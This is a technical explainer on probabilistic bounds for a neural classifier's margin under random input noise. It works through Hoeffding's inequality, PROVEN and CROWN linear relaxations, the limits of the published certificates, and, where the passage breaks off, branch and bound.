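# Probabilistic bounds on a classifier's margin and what they guarantee about the robustness of deep networks

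## What is a classifier's margin, and what can be bounded about it?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. The leading classifiers for images, speech and many other kinds of data are deep neural networks, but a very small change to the input can make such a network switch to a wrong answer. Engineers who want to use a network in a car, an aircraft or a medical device therefore need to measure how much disturbance its predictions can withstand. One family of methods does this by bounding the margin, which is the original answer's lead over a rival answer. These methods prove that, when random noise of a stated kind is added to the input, the margin stays at or above a chosen value with a probability of at least, say, 99.99 percent.

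People disagree about how useful such a proof is to a regulator. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) says that methods of this family "focus on worst-case behavior" and may therefore be inadequate for regulatory certification. This criticism seems odd at first, since a statement about random noise sounds like the opposite of a worst case. Whether it is fair depends on exactly what the bounds assert.

### Scores and margins

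A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies an activation function to the result (Bollig, 2026, *Verification of Neural Networks*). A common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer of a classifier outputs a score for each class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

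Let c be the class that the network predicts at the undisturbed input x₀, and let t be some rival class. The margin function is the difference of their scores:

g(x) = f_c(x) − f_t(x)

The class c stays fixed as x varies, and g(x) is positive when the network scores c above t and negative when it scores t above c. The definition deliberately omits the input's true label. Bollig points out that nobody can define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, whereas one can state mathematically that small changes should not alter the classification. Because the true label is omitted, a network that mistakes a dog for a cat can still have a large margin and be perfectly robust around that input.

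With ten classes, the predicted class has nine rivals and so nine margins, and the prediction stays the same only if all nine margins stay positive. A bound on one margin covers only one rival, but adding up the nine failure probabilities gives a bound that covers them all, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

The size of the margin also depends on the scale of the scores. Many networks end with a softmax step, which exponentiates every score and divides by the total, so that the outputs are positive and sum to one. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, and so the sign of the margin, but changes the margin's size. A margin of 10 between raw scores means that the softmax output for c is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the output for t, while the margin between two softmax outputs can never exceed 1. Most work requires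 only that the margin exceed a threshold a of zero, which means that c scores higher than t. A positive threshold requires c to lead by more than a, so its meaning depends on whether the margin is computed from raw scores or softmax outputs.

### The size of a disturbance

A norm measures the size of a disturbance by turning a vector of changes into a single number. Two common choices are the ℓ∞ norm and the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius ρ around an image contains every image in which no pixel has changed by more than ρ. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Radii in the two norms are not directly comparable. For example, changing every pixel of a 784-pixel image by ρ is a disturbance of size ρ in the ℓ∞ norm and √784 ρ = 28ρ in the ℓ2 norm.

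The minimum adversarial distortion is the size of the smallest disturbance that changes the prediction. Computing it would settle the worst-case question, because no smaller disturbance can change the prediction. For ReLU networks this computation is NP-complete, as Weng, Chen and colleagues (2019) note in *PROVEN*, a paper that supplies one of the main probabilistic bounds. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Each ReLU unit is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it outputs zero), and as long as every unit keeps its state, the margin is a linear function, which is easy to minimise. But the number of on/off patterns can double with every unit added, and the lowest margin may occur in any of them.

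According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), deciding whether a network's output reaches zero anywhere is NP-complete even when the network has a single input between 0 and 1 and no layer is wider than four units. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that even approximating the worst-case output of such a narrow network, applied a given number of times in a row, is NP-hard when a fixed error of just under a quarter is allowed.

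A shortcut to a safe radius is to divide the margin by its Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the margin can change per unit of disturbance. But *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that computing a Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the exponent in the running time must also grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

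These limits apply to the hardest networks of each kind, and exact verification succeeds on some small networks. For large ones, researchers instead compute a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distortion. The certified radius is the largest radius at which a method can prove its guarantee. The true safe radius may be larger, so a small certified radius can result from either a fragile network or a weak proof.

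### Every disturbance, or nearly every disturbance

There are two quite different things one might prove about the margin. Worst-case robustness is the statement

g(x) > 0 for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ρ,

and it has to hold for every rival class if the prediction itself is to be safe. Probabilistic robustness replaces "every" with a probability:

P[g(X) > a] ≥ 1 − η.

Here X is the input after a random disturbance drawn from a stated distribution, and η is the tolerated failure probability, the largest share of disturbances that may push the margin to a or below. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Xingyu Zhao (2025) contrasts asking whether any disturbance within the ball changes the prediction with asking what proportion of random disturbances do. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) treat probabilistic robustness as a relaxation of worst-case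 robustness that requires a model to withstand all but a small share of disturbances.

Worst-case robustness implies probabilistic robustness with a = 0 and η = 0, for any noise that stays inside the ball. The converse is false, because an attacker may easily find a region of failures that random noise almost never hits.

A value of η means little without its noise distribution, because changing the distribution can change the result a good deal at the same radius. Weng and colleagues attacked small image classifiers with random noise, using up to 300,000 samples on 100 test images that the networks had classified correctly. On one two-layer network for handwritten digits, with pixel values on a scale of width 1 and a radius of 0.25, noise spread evenly over the permitted range succeeded on 25 percent of the images. Noise that moved each pixel to one end of the range or the other with equal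 probability succeeded on 72 percent. These are success rates for a random search, whereas η measures the chance of an error on a single draw.

### The margin level reached with probability 1 − η

One can also turn the probabilistic statement round. Instead of fixing the threshold and asking for the probability, fix the probability and ask how high a margin the network reaches with it. Anderson and Sojoudi, in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, define this level as

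r̄(η) = the largest r such that P[g(X) ≥ r] ≥ 1 − η.

The level r̄(η) is a quantile of the margin. If it is zero or more, then with probability at least 1 − η the rival class does not get the higher score. The level never decreases as η grows, because a larger tolerance excludes more of the low-margin cases.

At η = 0, r̄(0) equals the worst-case margin, provided that the network is continuous and the worst case is taken over the support of the noise, that is, over all points whose every neighbourhood has a positive probability of containing X. Let r* be the lowest margin over this support. The margin is at least r* with probability one, so r̄(0) cannot be lower than r*. For any r above r*, some point of the support has a margin below r. By continuity, so do all points in some neighbourhood of it, and that neighbourhood has positive probability. Hence P[g(X) ≥ r] is less than one, so r̄(0)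 cannot exceed r*.

Anderson and Sojoudi state the equality without assuming that the network is continuous, but the argument depends on continuity. In a discontinuous network, a single bad point would lower r* without changing r̄(0), because the noise hits that point with probability zero. Robey and colleagues account for this in their version, where setting the tolerance to zero gives the essential supremum of the loss, a maximum that ignores sets of probability zero. The equality still holds for ReLU networks, which are continuous.

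The value of r* depends on the support of the noise. If the noise is Gaussian, the support is the whole space, and r* is the lowest margin anywhere. If the noise fills a ball, r* is the lowest margin in that ball. The probabilistic claim therefore approaches the usual worst-case claim as η goes to zero only when the noise can reach every part of the ball.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

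The radius ρ limits how far the input can move, and the tolerated failure probability η limits how often noise may cause a failure. Methods that estimate the margin's behaviour from random samples also have a sampling risk δ, the probability that an unlucky draw makes the guarantee false. The confidence is 1 − δ. A method that works from the network's weights and a known noise distribution, without sampling, has no δ.

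The literature does not keep to one notation, and the clashes are bad enough to cause misreadings.

| Source | Radius | Tolerated failure probability | Meaning of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | ε | 1 − γ | none |
| Anderson and Sojoudi | none, the noise is arbitrary | ε | the random disturbance |
| Levy and Katz | ε | 1 minus a robustness score | a cut-off for softmax scores |
| Robey and colleagues | a general set Δ | ρ | the disturbance |
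| Xingyu Zhao | γ (and η is the ball itself) | 1 minus a robustness score | the disturbance |

So ε is a distance in one paper and a probability in the next. Levy and Katz count a changed prediction as a failure only if the wrong class gets a softmax score of at least their δ, reasoning that a system would warn its operator about a low-confidence answer. Their robustness score can therefore be higher than one that counts every changed prediction as a failure.

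"Confidence" is the most misleading term. Weng and colleagues report certificates "with at least a 99.99% confidence", and explain this as a metric that is "almost 100% guaranteed to be certified". The 99.99 percent is the probability that the margin stays positive under the noise, which is 1 − η in the terms used above, with η = 10⁻⁴. A statistician would take it to mean a sampling risk of 0.01 percent, but the method draws no samples, and its bound is certain given its assumptions about the noise.

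### Hoeffding's inequality and a linear example

Why should giving up one disturbance in ten thousand buy anything? The effect is clearest for a margin that is linear in the input, and the tool is an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Let Y₁, …, Yₙ be independent random variables, with each Yᵢ confined to an interval from aᵢ to bᵢ, and let S be their sum. Then for any t > 0

P[S − E(S) ≥ t] ≤ exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²).

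Vershynin, in *High-Dimensional Probability*, first proves the bound for sums S = Σ aᵢXᵢ, where the Xᵢ are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For any λ > 0, S reaches t exactly when exp(λS) reaches exp(λt), and by Markov's inequality the probability of this is at most exp(−λt) times the average of exp(λS). Because the Xᵢ are independent, this average is a product of factors cosh(λaᵢ), each at most exp(λ²aᵢ²/2). Multiplying them gives the bound exp(−λt + λ²‖a‖₂²/2), where ‖a‖₂ is the ℓ2 norm of the coefficients. This is smallest at λ = t/‖a‖₂², where it equals exp(−t²/(2‖a‖₂²)). The bound depends on the coefficients only through the sum of their squares, and everything below relies on this.

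Suppose a margin g(x) = w·x + b has 784 inputs, one for each pixel in a 28 × 28 image. Every weight is +1 or −1, and the margin at the undisturbed input is 10.

In the worst case, every pixel moves by the full ρ in whichever direction lowers the margin. The margin then falls by ρ times the sum of the absolute weights, the ℓ1 norm ‖w‖₁ = 784. The worst-case radius is therefore 10/784 = 0.0128, or about three levels on a 256-level grey scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhilin Zhao, 2026) gives the general rule that the distance from a point to a linear decision boundary is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. Here the distance is measured in ℓ∞, whose dual is ℓ1.

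Suppose instead that the disturbances of the pixels are independent, have mean zero and stay between −ρ and ρ. Each term of the weighted sum lies in an interval of width 2ρ, so Hoeffding's inequality gives

P[g(X) ≤ 0] ≤ exp(−10² / (2ρ²‖w‖₂²)), with ‖w‖₂ = √784 = 28.

Setting the right-hand side equal to η and solving for the radius gives ρ = 10 / (28·√(2 ln(1/η))). For η = 10⁻⁴, the square root is 4.29 and the radius is 0.083, or about 21 grey levels. This radius is six and a half times the worst-case radius, but it allows a failure probability of up to 0.01 percent.

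At a fixed radius of ρ = 0.05, the worst-case margin is 10 − 784 × 0.05 = −29.2, but the quantile level, which the margin reaches with probability 99.99 percent, is at least 10 − 28 × 4.29 × 0.05, or about 4.

The gain comes from replacing the ℓ1 norm of the weights with the ℓ2 norm. An attacker can make all 784 small changes push the same way, so their effects add. Independent noise pushes some pixels one way and some the other, so most of the effects cancel and what is left grows with the square root of the number of pixels. The gain therefore depends on how evenly the weights are spread. If one pixel had a weight of 784 and the others had zero, the two norms would be equal and no effects would cancel. Hoeffding's inequality would then give a radius of 0.003, which is smaller than the radius from the worst-case calculation, so one would use the worst-case radius instead.

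Making the tolerance η 100,000 times stricter, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹, shrinks the radius by only a third, to 0.055. The radius changes slowly because η enters only through the square root of its logarithm, which rises from 4.29 to 6.44. Below an η of roughly 10⁻¹⁷⁰ the formula stops being useful, because it gives a radius smaller than 0.0128, and every perturbation of size 0.0128 is already safe. The inequality can also be loose at much larger values of η. Vershynin calls it quite sharp for coin-toss noise but possibly too conservative for other bounded variables. For example, noise spread evenly between −ρ and ρ has only a third of the variance of coin-toss noise with the same limits, but the inequality gives the same bound for both.

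The favorable bound depends on independence, which is a strong assumption about the physical world. Suppose all the weights are +1 and the disturbance is a change of brightness that shifts every pixel by the same amount, up or down with equal odds. Each pixel's change still has mean zero and stays within its limits. But the changes no longer cancel, and at a radius of 0.013 the classifier chooses the rival class half the time.

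The margin of a deep network is not a weighted sum of its inputs, so none of this applies to it directly. Weng and colleagues therefore bound the margin above and below by two linear functions throughout the ball, then apply Hoeffding's inequality to the lower one.

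## How do linear bounds on a network bound the probability of error?

Weng and colleagues took their two linear functions from existing tools for proving worst-case robustness. Two of these tools, Fast-Lin and CROWN, date from 2018. A third, CNN-Cert, extended the idea in 2019 to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. PROVEN adds a short probability calculation after the linear functions are fixed, so the calculation can't make up for places where they fit the margin badly.

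### Two lines around a ReLU

The input to each ReLU is its pre-activation z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. Suppose z stays between l and u for every input in the ball of radius ρ. If l is zero or more, the ReLU always outputs z, and if u is zero or less, it always outputs zero. In either case the neuron is "stable" and linear over this range, so its relaxation is exact, as *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

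If l is negative and u positive, the neuron is unstable and the kink of the ReLU lies inside the range. The ReLU then lies below the chord that joins its two end points, and above any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for l ≤ z ≤ u.

Fast-Lin gives the lower line the same slope as the chord. CROWN leaves the lower slope free, and its adaptive version picks 1 if u is larger than |l| and 0 otherwise. In the first hidden layer, the undisturbed value of z is the midpoint of the range. At this midpoint, the adaptive lower line coincides with the ReLU, while Fast-Lin's lower line lies below it unless z is zero. The chord lies above the ReLU there by half of u or half of |l|, whichever is smaller, and this gap widens as the radius grows.

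The next step is to pass the lines back to the input. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant. To bound it from below, CROWN replaces each output that has a positive weight by its lower line and each output that has a negative weight by its upper line. The result is linear in the pre-activations of that layer, which are themselves weighted sums of the outputs one layer earlier. CROWN substitutes again, layer by layer, until only the input is left:

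g_L(x) = A·x + d ≤ g(x).

The opposite choices give an upper function g_U. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) compares this method to backpropagation, which computes gradients during training. Both work from the output back to the input, but this method passes back linear bounds instead of derivatives.

All of this requires a range from l to u for every neuron. According to *Certified but Private* (2026), CROWN finds these ranges with the same procedure, moving forward through the layers and running a backward pass from each one to the input using the ranges already found. At the last layer, it bounds the difference between two class scores directly. This gives a tighter bound than bounding each score separately, because anything that raises or lowers both scores together cancels in the difference. A variant avoids the extra backward passes by computing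 the intermediate ranges with interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest possible values of the terms to get l and the largest to get u. This takes less computation but gives less precise bounds.

### A network with two neurons, worked by hand

Take a margin with two inputs and two hidden neurons,

g(x) = 3 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and an undisturbed input of (0, 0), where the margin is 3. Let each input move by up to ρ. Both pre-activations then range from −2ρ to 2ρ, so both neurons are unstable, and the chord over that range is z/2 + ρ. Both neurons have negative weights in the margin, so the lower bound uses the chord twice:

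g_L(x) = 3 − [(x₁ + x₂)/2 + ρ] − [(x₁ − x₂)/2 + ρ] = 3 − 2ρ − x₁.

In the worst case x₁ equals ρ and the lower function falls to 3 − 3ρ, so the certified radius is 1. The true safe radius is 1.5, because the two ReLUs never add up to more than 2ρ. The certified radius is a third smaller because a chord is exact only at the two ends of its range, and no input in the ball puts both neurons at an end of their ranges.

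Now suppose the noise is random, with ρ = 1.2 and the two disturbances independent and uniformly distributed between −1.2 and 1.2. The lower function, 0.6 − x₁, is positive whenever the first disturbance is below 0.6. This happens 75 percent of the time, so the margin is positive with at least that probability. The true probability is 100 percent, since 1.2 is below 1.5. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the same lower function, gives a lower bound of only 1 − exp(−0.6²/(2 × 1.2²)), or about 12 percent.

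The linear bounds lower the figure from 100 to 75 percent, and Hoeffding's inequality lowers it further to 12 percent. The inequality is so loose here because the lower linear bound depends on only one input, so variation in other inputs can't offset variation in that one.

At the undisturbed input x₀, the lower function equals 3 − 2ρ, which reaches zero at a radius of 1.5 even though the margin at x₀ is still 3. The value g_L(x₀), written μ in the formulas below, controls how large a radius the probabilistic certificates can cover.

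### The theorem and the two formulas

PROVEN's main theorem fits on one line, and Weng and colleagues put it that way in their conference slides. For any threshold a,

P[g_L(X) > a] ≤ P[g(X) > a] ≤ P[g_U(X) > a].

For any draw of X, if the lower function exceeds a, so does the margin, and if the margin exceeds a, so does the upper function. The probability that the margin exceeds a therefore lies between the probabilities that the lower and upper functions do. This bounds a probability that is hard to compute for a deep network, using only weighted sums of random variables, which are easy to analyze.

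For independent disturbances, Weng and colleagues offer two ways to answer the easy question. One can combine the distributions of the terms A₁X₁, A₂X₂ and so on by convolution, which gives the exact distribution of the sum but becomes awkward when there are many inputs. Or one can use Hoeffding's inequality. If each disturbance has mean zero and stays within ±ρ, then for μ ≥ a

P[g(X) > a] ≥ 1 − exp(−(μ − a)² / (2ρ²‖A‖₂²)).

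If μ is below a, the formula gives only the trivial lower bound of zero. Weng and colleagues also require the noise to be symmetric and list asymmetric noise as future work. But Hoeffding's inequality needs only a mean of zero, so the formula already covers asymmetric noise. A certificate at radius ρ therefore holds for any independent, zero-mean noise within ±ρ.

The paper gives a matching Hoeffding formula for the upper bound, but it is never informative when the threshold is zero. It is informative only if g_U(x₀) is at or below the threshold, and g_U(x₀) is at least the undisturbed margin, which is positive. These formulas can therefore certify that a rival class rarely wins, but not that it often does.

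For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, a weighted sum of the inputs is itself Gaussian, and no inequality is necessary:

P[g_L(X) > a] = Φ((μ − a)/σ_L), with σ_L² = AΣAᵀ,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A probability of 99.99 percent requires μ to exceed a by 3.72 σ_L. This formula handles correlated noise correctly, since Σ contains the correlations. It has a different problem, which comes from the fact that Gaussian noise has no outer limit.

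To find the largest radius, Weng and colleagues use bisection. They try a radius, check whether the condition holds, and move up or down by half the remaining interval. In the worst-case version, the condition is that the minimum of the lower function over the ball, μ − ρ‖A‖₁, is positive. In the Hoeffding version with a = 0, it is

μ ≥ ρ‖A‖₂ √(2 ln(1/η)).

The extra cost is small because both versions use the same linear functions.

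### Covering every rival class

The theorem covers only one rival class. In the abstract of a 2018 preprint, however, Weng and colleagues promise the probability that the classifier's "top-1 prediction cannot be altered". That requires covering all the rival classes at once, and the published paper does not include this step.

Adding up the failure probabilities for all the rival classes gives an upper bound on the probability of error, where a failure means that the margin over that class is not positive. The bound holds however strongly the margins depend on one another, which matters because the same noise affects all of them.

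With ten classes, nine certificates of 99.99 percent each together guarantee the prediction with 99.91 percent probability. With 200 classes, as in the TinyImageNet photo collection, 199 such certificates guarantee it with only 98.01 percent probability.

Restoring the full 99.99 percent guarantee reduces the radius only modestly, since η enters only through a logarithm. With nine rivals, each is allowed a failure probability of η/9, and the factor √(2 ln(1/η)) rises from 4.29 to 4.78. For fixed linear functions this would shrink the radius by a tenth, but in practice the loss is usually smaller because the linear bounds are tighter on a smaller ball. With 199 rivals the factor is 5.39. The failure probability doesn't have to be split equally. At each trial radius one can add up the Hoeffding terms for all the rivals and check whether the total is below η, so that rivals with very low scores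 use up almost none of it. The closest rival now limits the radius, which is a more serious restriction than the larger factor. A certificate for one chosen rival may concern a class that the network was never likely to predict.

### What the experiments gained

Weng and colleagues compared the worst-case radius with the Hoeffding radius on networks that classify images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and TinyImageNet. Pixel values ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. The figures are averages over 10 random test images for the fully connected networks and 100 for the convolutional ones. The 5 percent column gives the largest radius at which the method can prove that the rival class scores lower in at least 5 percent of draws.

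| Network | Worst-case radius | Radius at 99.99% | Radius at 5% | Gain at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 0.05818 | 1.76× |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.02397 | 0.03524 | 0.03601 | 1.47× |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 0.01295 | 1.34× |
| MNIST, 2-layer convolutional, arctan | 0.03747 | 0.13114 | 0.23028 | 3.50× |
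| CIFAR, 7 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 | 1.11× |
| TinyImageNet, 7-layer convolutional, ReLU | 0.07245 | 0.07367 | 0.07370 | 1.02× |

On the two-layer digit network, accepting one failure in ten thousand raises the radius from about 8 grey levels to about 14 on a 256-level scale. The gain is greatest, a factor of 3.5, on a shallow network with the smooth activation function arctan, and is close to zero on the largest network.

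The CIFAR radii are tiny in absolute terms. Rounding a pixel to one of 256 levels, which Weng and colleagues name as one source of random noise, moves it by up to 0.00196. The average worst-case radius is just below that figure, and the average probabilistic radius is just above it. So for this network, the gain from the probabilistic method is roughly that it can certify predictions against rounding.

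Lowering the guaranteed probability from 99.99 percent to 5 percent removes almost the whole guarantee, yet it increases the two-layer network's radius by less than 5 percent, from 0.05560 to 0.05818 in the 5 percent column. If the probability calculation were what limited the radius, the radius would have grown much more.

For the ReLU networks, the certified radius is limited by μ, the value of the lower function at the undisturbed image. As the ball grows, more neurons become unstable, the chords rise further above the ReLUs, and μ falls. Once μ reaches zero, symmetric noise puts the lower function at or below zero in at least half of all draws, so no certificate above 50 percent is possible. The reported radii suggest that this happens at about 0.0583 for the two-layer network. Even calculating the probability exactly for the same linear functions could therefore extend the 99.99 percent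 radius by at most about 5 percent. The arctan network's radius, by contrast, still grows by three quarters as the guaranteed probability drops from 99.99 to 5 percent, which leaves room for a sharper inequality.

Better lines help much more. With Fast-Lin's parallel lines, the same two-layer network has a worst-case radius of 0.02904 and a 99.99 percent radius of 0.03572. Switching to CROWN raises the worst-case radius by 9 percent but the probabilistic one by 56 percent, probably because CROWN's adaptive lower line is exact at the undisturbed value in the first layer, which keeps μ higher. Independent noise mostly leaves the weighted sum near its central value, where the line fits well, while an attacker pushes the input to a corner of the ball, where that fit is less useful.

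The bounds get looser with depth because each layer's lines are based on ranges that are already too wide. Weng and colleagues suggest that this explains the shrinking gains, and *Fastened CROWN* (2019) provides evidence for it. In tests on ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer, optimising the choice of lines increased CROWN's worst-case radius by 11 percent at four layers and 25 percent at twelve. A slower method based on linear programming increased it by 12 and 37 percent at the same depths.

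### Were the lines valid at the larger radii?

The theorem requires g_L to lie below the margin at every input the noise can produce. PROVEN's proof assumes this inequality for every point in space, but CROWN guarantees it only inside the ball used to compute the ranges l and u.

The two-neuron network shows how linear bounds can fail outside the radius they were computed for. The lines for a radius of 1 give the lower function g_L(x) = 1 − x₁. At the point (0, 4), this function equals 1, but the true margin is −1. If someone applies the same lines to noise spread evenly over ±4, the lower function is positive in 62.5 percent of draws. The resulting certificate, that the margin is positive with probability at least 62.5 percent, is false because the true probability is 59 percent.

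A sound bisection must therefore recompute the ranges and lines at each trial radius. The PROVEN paper mentions "a few additional binary searches" without specifying whether each step recomputes them, but its results show that the lines did change. If the lines had stayed fixed, so would μ and A, and the radius would have been inversely proportional to √(2 ln(1/η)). This factor is 4.29 at 99.99 percent and 0.32 at 5 percent, so the radius would have grown 13-fold between the two columns. It grew by only 5 percent on the two-layer network, and by a factor of 3.4 in the paper's most extreme case, a digit network trained to resist attacks. Growth this small is possible only if the lines loosen as the ball expands.

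The experimental section mistakenly describes the noise as confined to the worst-case radius, then reports larger certified radii. Noise within the worst-case radius cannot make the rival class win, so there would be nothing left to certify. The Hoeffding formula assumes noise that fills the trial ball, which is consistent with the tables. So the method is sound for independent, bounded noise and one rival class.

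### Noise that moves many pixels together

The Hoeffding result does not extend to all correlated noise for which the weighted sum of the disturbances is symmetric, although Weng and colleagues remark that it does. A small change to the earlier brightness example shows this. A fair coin toss now decides whether every pixel moves by ρ in the direction that lowers g_L or by ρ in the opposite direction. The weighted sum is symmetric, since it equals either −ρ‖A‖₁ or +ρ‖A‖₁, but half of all draws reach the worst case for g_L. At any radius beyond the worst-case one, the certificate therefore drops from 99.99 percent to 50 percent.

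Symmetry ensures that high and low sums are equally likely, but not that the pixels' effects cancel. If each disturbance has mean zero given all the earlier ones, Azuma's inequality, a 1967 extension of Hoeffding's, gives the same bound.

The paper also suggests that the results may extend to some forms of negative correlation. For this to work, the pixels' effects on the margin must cancel, which negative correlation alone doesn't ensure. If two pixels tend to move in opposite directions and their weights have opposite signs, their effects add up.

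The Gaussian formula avoids this weakness. If the noise follows the coin-toss pattern with Gaussian strength, so that each pixel has standard deviation σ, the formula gives σ_L = σ‖A‖₁, which correctly includes no benefit from cancellation. Weng and colleagues tested correlated Gaussian noise, but their radii differ from those for independent noise by at most 0.2 percent. The covariance matrices they chose evidently had little effect on the variance of the weighted sum, so the experiment is little help in judging the effect of noise that lines up with the weights.

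### Gaussian noise that leaves the ball

A Gaussian disturbance can be arbitrarily large, so part of its distribution always lies outside the ball, where the linear bounds are not guaranteed to hold. Weng and colleagues address this with the three-sigma rule, limiting the standard deviation σ to a third of the ball's radius so that "99.7% of the density is within the ℓp ball".

That is true for a single pixel, but a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and a point lies inside the ℓ∞ ball only if all of them stay within ρ. If the noise is independent across pixels, the probability of this is 0.9973⁷⁸⁴, or 12 percent. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 inputs, only about one draw in 4,000 stays inside the ball. The rule would work if the noise were perfectly correlated across pixels, but then the pixels' effects would no longer cancel.

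The certificates of 99.99 percent for Gaussian noise are therefore unproven, though they may well be true, since a network does not suddenly fail when a few pixels stray slightly beyond ρ. The largest gains in the slides, up to 5.4 times for standard networks and 7 times for networks trained to resist attacks, match those in the tables for Gaussian noise. The largest gain with bounded noise is 3.5 times.

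A valid bound subtracts the probability of leaving the ball:

P[g(X) > a] ≥ P[g_L(X) > a] − P[X lies outside the ball].

With σ = ρ/3 and 784 independent pixels, subtracting this term lowers the bound from 99.99 percent to 12 percent. Reducing the term to 10⁻⁴, which is the entire allowed probability of failure, requires σ to be about ρ/5.3. Reserving half of that probability for the margin requires about ρ/5.4.

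This repair reduces the σ that can be certified by about 40 percent for the two-layer convolutional ReLU network on digits. The reported Gaussian radius is 0.06975, which corresponds to a σ of 0.0233. The lower function reaches zero at the undisturbed image at an average radius of 0.0726, so a repaired certificate can allow a σ of at most 0.0726/5.3, or 0.0137. If the physical disturbance has a hard limit, for example because a sensor saturates, truncating the noise distribution at ±ρ avoids the problem. Independent noise truncated this way is bounded, so the Hoeffding formula covers it without any subtraction.

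One can also bound the probability without the ball. Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory (2026), in *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?*, built a test of whether a statistical model of patients' risks fits the data. The test arranges the model's errors in a 6 × 6 grid, which a small convolutional network turns into a score. A score above a threshold counts as evidence of a bad fit. The researchers wanted to prove that the network detects a given pattern of errors at least 95 percent of the time when Gaussian noise is added to the grid. This means proving P[g(X) > a] ≥ 0.95, where g is the score and a is the threshold. They credit PROVEN with introducing certificates of this type.

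They run CROWN layer by layer, but compute each neuron's range from the distribution of its pre-activation instead of from how far it can move within a ball. Each linear bound on a pre-activation is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so its mean and standard deviation are known exactly. They take the neuron's range to be everything within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean, which leaves a probability of about 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ on each side. Their network has 3,200 ReLU and maximum units with two sides each, so the probability that any range fails is at most 6,400 × 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.025. If no range fails, all the linear bounds are valid and the final lower function lies below the score. The other 0.025 of the allowed error probability covers the chance that this lower function falls to the threshold. In simulations, at least one range failed in 0.35 percent of draws, well below the 2.5 percent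 allowed.

Besides being sound, this accounting lets cancellation narrow the ranges in every layer, whereas PROVEN uses worst-case ranges inside the network and brings in probability only at the last step. If a first-layer neuron has the same weights as the linear example, its pre-activation can move by up to 784ρ within an ℓ∞ ball of radius ρ. With independent noise bounded by ρ, the probability that it moves by more than 170ρ in a given direction is at most 10⁻⁸. Narrower ranges leave fewer neurons unstable and bring the chords closer to the ReLUs.

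The result was still very loose. Even in an improved version that counts only the ranges the final bound relies on, the error pattern had to be 4.4 to 7.2 times as strong as necessary before the certificate reached 95 percent. Because the number of patients required grows with the square of that strength, the certificate required 19 to 52 times the true sample size. For one pattern, Ebrahim and colleagues also split the input space into 33 regions and bounded each one separately, but this reduced the required strength by only about 1 percent. More than 2,000 of the 3,200 units were still unstable at the relevant strengths. Even with tighter relaxations and better intermediate ranges, the certificate still required at least about ten times the true sample size.

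## Can the probability be computed exactly or bounded more tightly?

PROVEN uses one pair of linear functions for the whole ball, and they fit badly when many ReLUs have input ranges that include zero, where the ReLU bends. One remedy is to split the problem into pieces and bound each separately, because linear functions fit better on smaller pieces. Verifiers for worst-case robustness already use this method, called branch and bound, and several groups have extended it to probabilities.

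The procedure starts with a single piece that covers the inputs the noise can produce, and bounds the margin on it. If the lower bound is above the threshold a, every input in the piece is safe. If the upper bound is at or below a, every input in it fails. In either case the piece is settled and needs no more work. Otherwise the algorithm cuts the piece in two and tries again. At every stage,

P[settled safe pieces] ≤ P[g(X) > a] ≤ 1 − P[settled failing pieces],

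and the gap between the two sides is the probability of the undecided pieces. The search can stop as soon as the left side reaches 1 − η. It can also stop when the right side drops below 1 − η, which proves that the network misses the requirement.

### Two cuts on a two-input network

Suppose the earlier network g(x) = 3 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) now has two independent disturbances, each spread evenly between −2 and 2, so that the noise fills a square of area 16. The margin is zero or negative on a region of area 2.25 at the right-hand side of the square, so the true probability of a positive margin is 13.75/16, or 85.9 percent. PROVEN's lower function at this radius is −1 − x₁, which is positive only when x₁ is below −1, so PROVEN guarantees a probability of only 25 percent.

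Cutting the input region into parts can tighten the bounds. If the square is cut along x₁ = 0, both pre-activations in the left half range from −4 to 2, the chord is (z + 4)/3, and the lower function is (1 − 2x₁)/3. This function is at least 1/3 throughout the left half, so that half is safe and the lower bound on the probability rises to 50 percent. The right half contains both safe and failing inputs and stays undecided. A second cut that halves its range of x₁ or x₂ improves neither bound, because both new rectangles still contain some points with a positive margin and some with a margin of zero or less. If the second cut is at x₁ = 1, a third at x₁ = 1.5 splits off a strip where the margin is never positive, which lowers the upper bound to 87.5 percent.

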